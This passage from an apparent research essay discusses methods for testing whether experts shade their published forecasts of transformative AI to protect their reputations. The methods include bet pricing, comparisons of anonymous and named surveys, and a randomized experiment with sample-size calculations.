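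Comparing a forecaster's anonymous and named forecasts works only if she trusts the researcher. Marinovic and colleagues suggest using existing data, by pooling the forecasts of economists who take part in both anonymous and named surveys and testing whether the two sets differ. They think researchers may now be able to match individuals across the surveys, because the list of participants in the Philadelphia survey has become available. Economists often seem to send both surveys the same number, so matching figures would not prove honesty, but a consistent gap would be strong evidence against it.

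Forecasts can be compared with decisions, which are harder to fake than answers. Someone who publishes a forecast of 2045 but stops paying into a pension, or a company that names a late date but hires as if it expected an early one, may expect a different date from the one they published. A decision can have many other causes, so this evidence is most useful when the person explains the decision at the time.

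The price someone will pay for a bet can show what they believe. Suppose Ana has published a forecast of 2036, and a researcher privately offers her a contract that pays £100 if the event happens by the end of 2032. If she really expects 2036 and assumes a constant hazard, she thinks the contract has a 34% chance of paying out and should pay up to £34 for it. If she secretly expects 2032, she should pay up to £50.

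But she would have to wait six years for her money. If she really expected 2032 and could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the contract would be worth only about £37 to her today. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that her published date was nearly honest. The stake should therefore earn interest until the bet is settled. A contract on transformative AI has another problem, because money may be worth much more or much less to her if machines do nearly all the work.

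Public bets are less useful here. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor made his predicted date more famous, and a forecaster may accept bad odds to advertise her confidence. Large markets in which traders have no reputation to protect seem to do better. After removing rapid changes that looked like trading noise, Augenblick and Rabin found that prices for individual sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair moved about as much as they should. But sporting events finish within hours, so traders there don't have to weigh a payment that is decades away.

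### Names and reminders assigned at random

An experiment can randomly assign which experts are named with their forecasts, which the other tests leave to circumstance. A researcher would first ask every expert for a confidential forecast, then tell a randomly chosen half that their next forecast will appear under their name. If the groups are large, they should be similar in ability, optimism and past errors, so a difference between the dates in their second forecasts must come from the expectation of being named.

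That would show that an audience changes forecasts, but not that past errors are the reason. An expert may instead be moving toward the consensus or, like the named stock analysts, toward what clients want to hear.

The researcher could instead show a randomly chosen half of the experts a page about failed AI predictions and the rest a neutral page of the same length. If the first group named later dates, fear would be only one possible cause. The page is also evidence, so an expert who hadn't known how often her field had been wrong could honestly name a later date after reading it.

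The most telling result comes from doing both at once, with four groups. The figures in this table are invented.

| Median horizon | Neutral page | Page about failed predictions | Effect of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers | 20 years | 22 years | 10% longer |
| Named answers | 21 years | 27.7 years | 32% longer |

Anonymous experts can learn from the page as well as named ones can, so the 10% increase in their horizons measures learning. Naming experts lengthens their horizons by 5% when nobody has mentioned failure. The page lengthens named experts' horizons by 32%, so the interaction between naming and the page is a factor of 1.32/1.10, or 20%. Experts in this example name much later dates only when they have both an audience and a fresh reminder of what happened to earlier forecasters, which is the pattern that fear of repeating an error should produce. If the page lengthened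 both groups' horizons by the same 10%, learning alone would explain its effect.

Another explanation for the interaction is that named experts might read the page more carefully and learn more from it, since having to answer for a judgement sometimes makes people more attentive to evidence. The researcher could check this by asking them afterwards for a second, confidential forecast. An expert who had learned more would repeat her late date, while one who had been frightened would return to an earlier date, unless she felt obliged to be consistent.

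Refusals could distort the results more. Suppose the 20% of experts with the shortest horizons decline to answer once they hear that their names will appear. If the natural logarithm of the horizon is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, the median horizon of those who remain will be about 22% longer, although nobody has changed an answer. The researcher therefore needs a confidential forecast from everyone beforehand, so that she can see who dropped out and measure how much each remaining expert's forecast changed.

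The page would also remind most experts of other people's failures. To test the fear of repeating one's *own* error, a researcher would have to recruit forecasters who published predictions for dates that have passed, and there may not be enough of them for an experiment.

### How many experts it would take

The size of the experiment depends on how much people's horizons change for unrelated reasons. Suppose the change in the logarithm of the horizon between the two forecasts has a standard deviation σ of 0.8, which is an assumption rather than a measurement. The researcher wants to detect a horizon that is 20% longer in one group than in another, which is a difference δ of ln 1.2, or 0.182. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs

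n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 0.64/0.0332 ≈ 300 people.

A simple comparison of named and anonymous experts would need about 600 people in total. Splitting the 49-person panel into two equal groups would have reliably detected a difference only if one group's horizon was at least about 90% longer than the other's.

The interaction is harder to measure because it compares two differences, each with its own noise. Measuring it takes about 600 people in each of the four groups, or 2,400 altogether. The largest AI Impacts survey collected 1,714 forecasts of HLMI. With that many forecasts split evenly among the groups, a researcher could expect to find an interaction of about 24% or more, but would often miss a smaller one. AI Impacts already assigns respondents to different wordings at random, so a similar survey could include the experiment. Getting enough respondents to answer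 under their own names would be more difficult.

These numbers are sensitive to the assumed value of σ. The simple comparison would need 75 people per group if σ were 0.4 and about 680 if it were 1.2. A small pilot survey that asked the same people twice would give a better estimate of σ. The size of the effect matters as much. When Ana privately expects 2032 and publishes 2036, her horizon grows from six years to ten, an increase of 67%. If reputation distorted most experts' dates by that much, about 40 people per group would be enough to show it.
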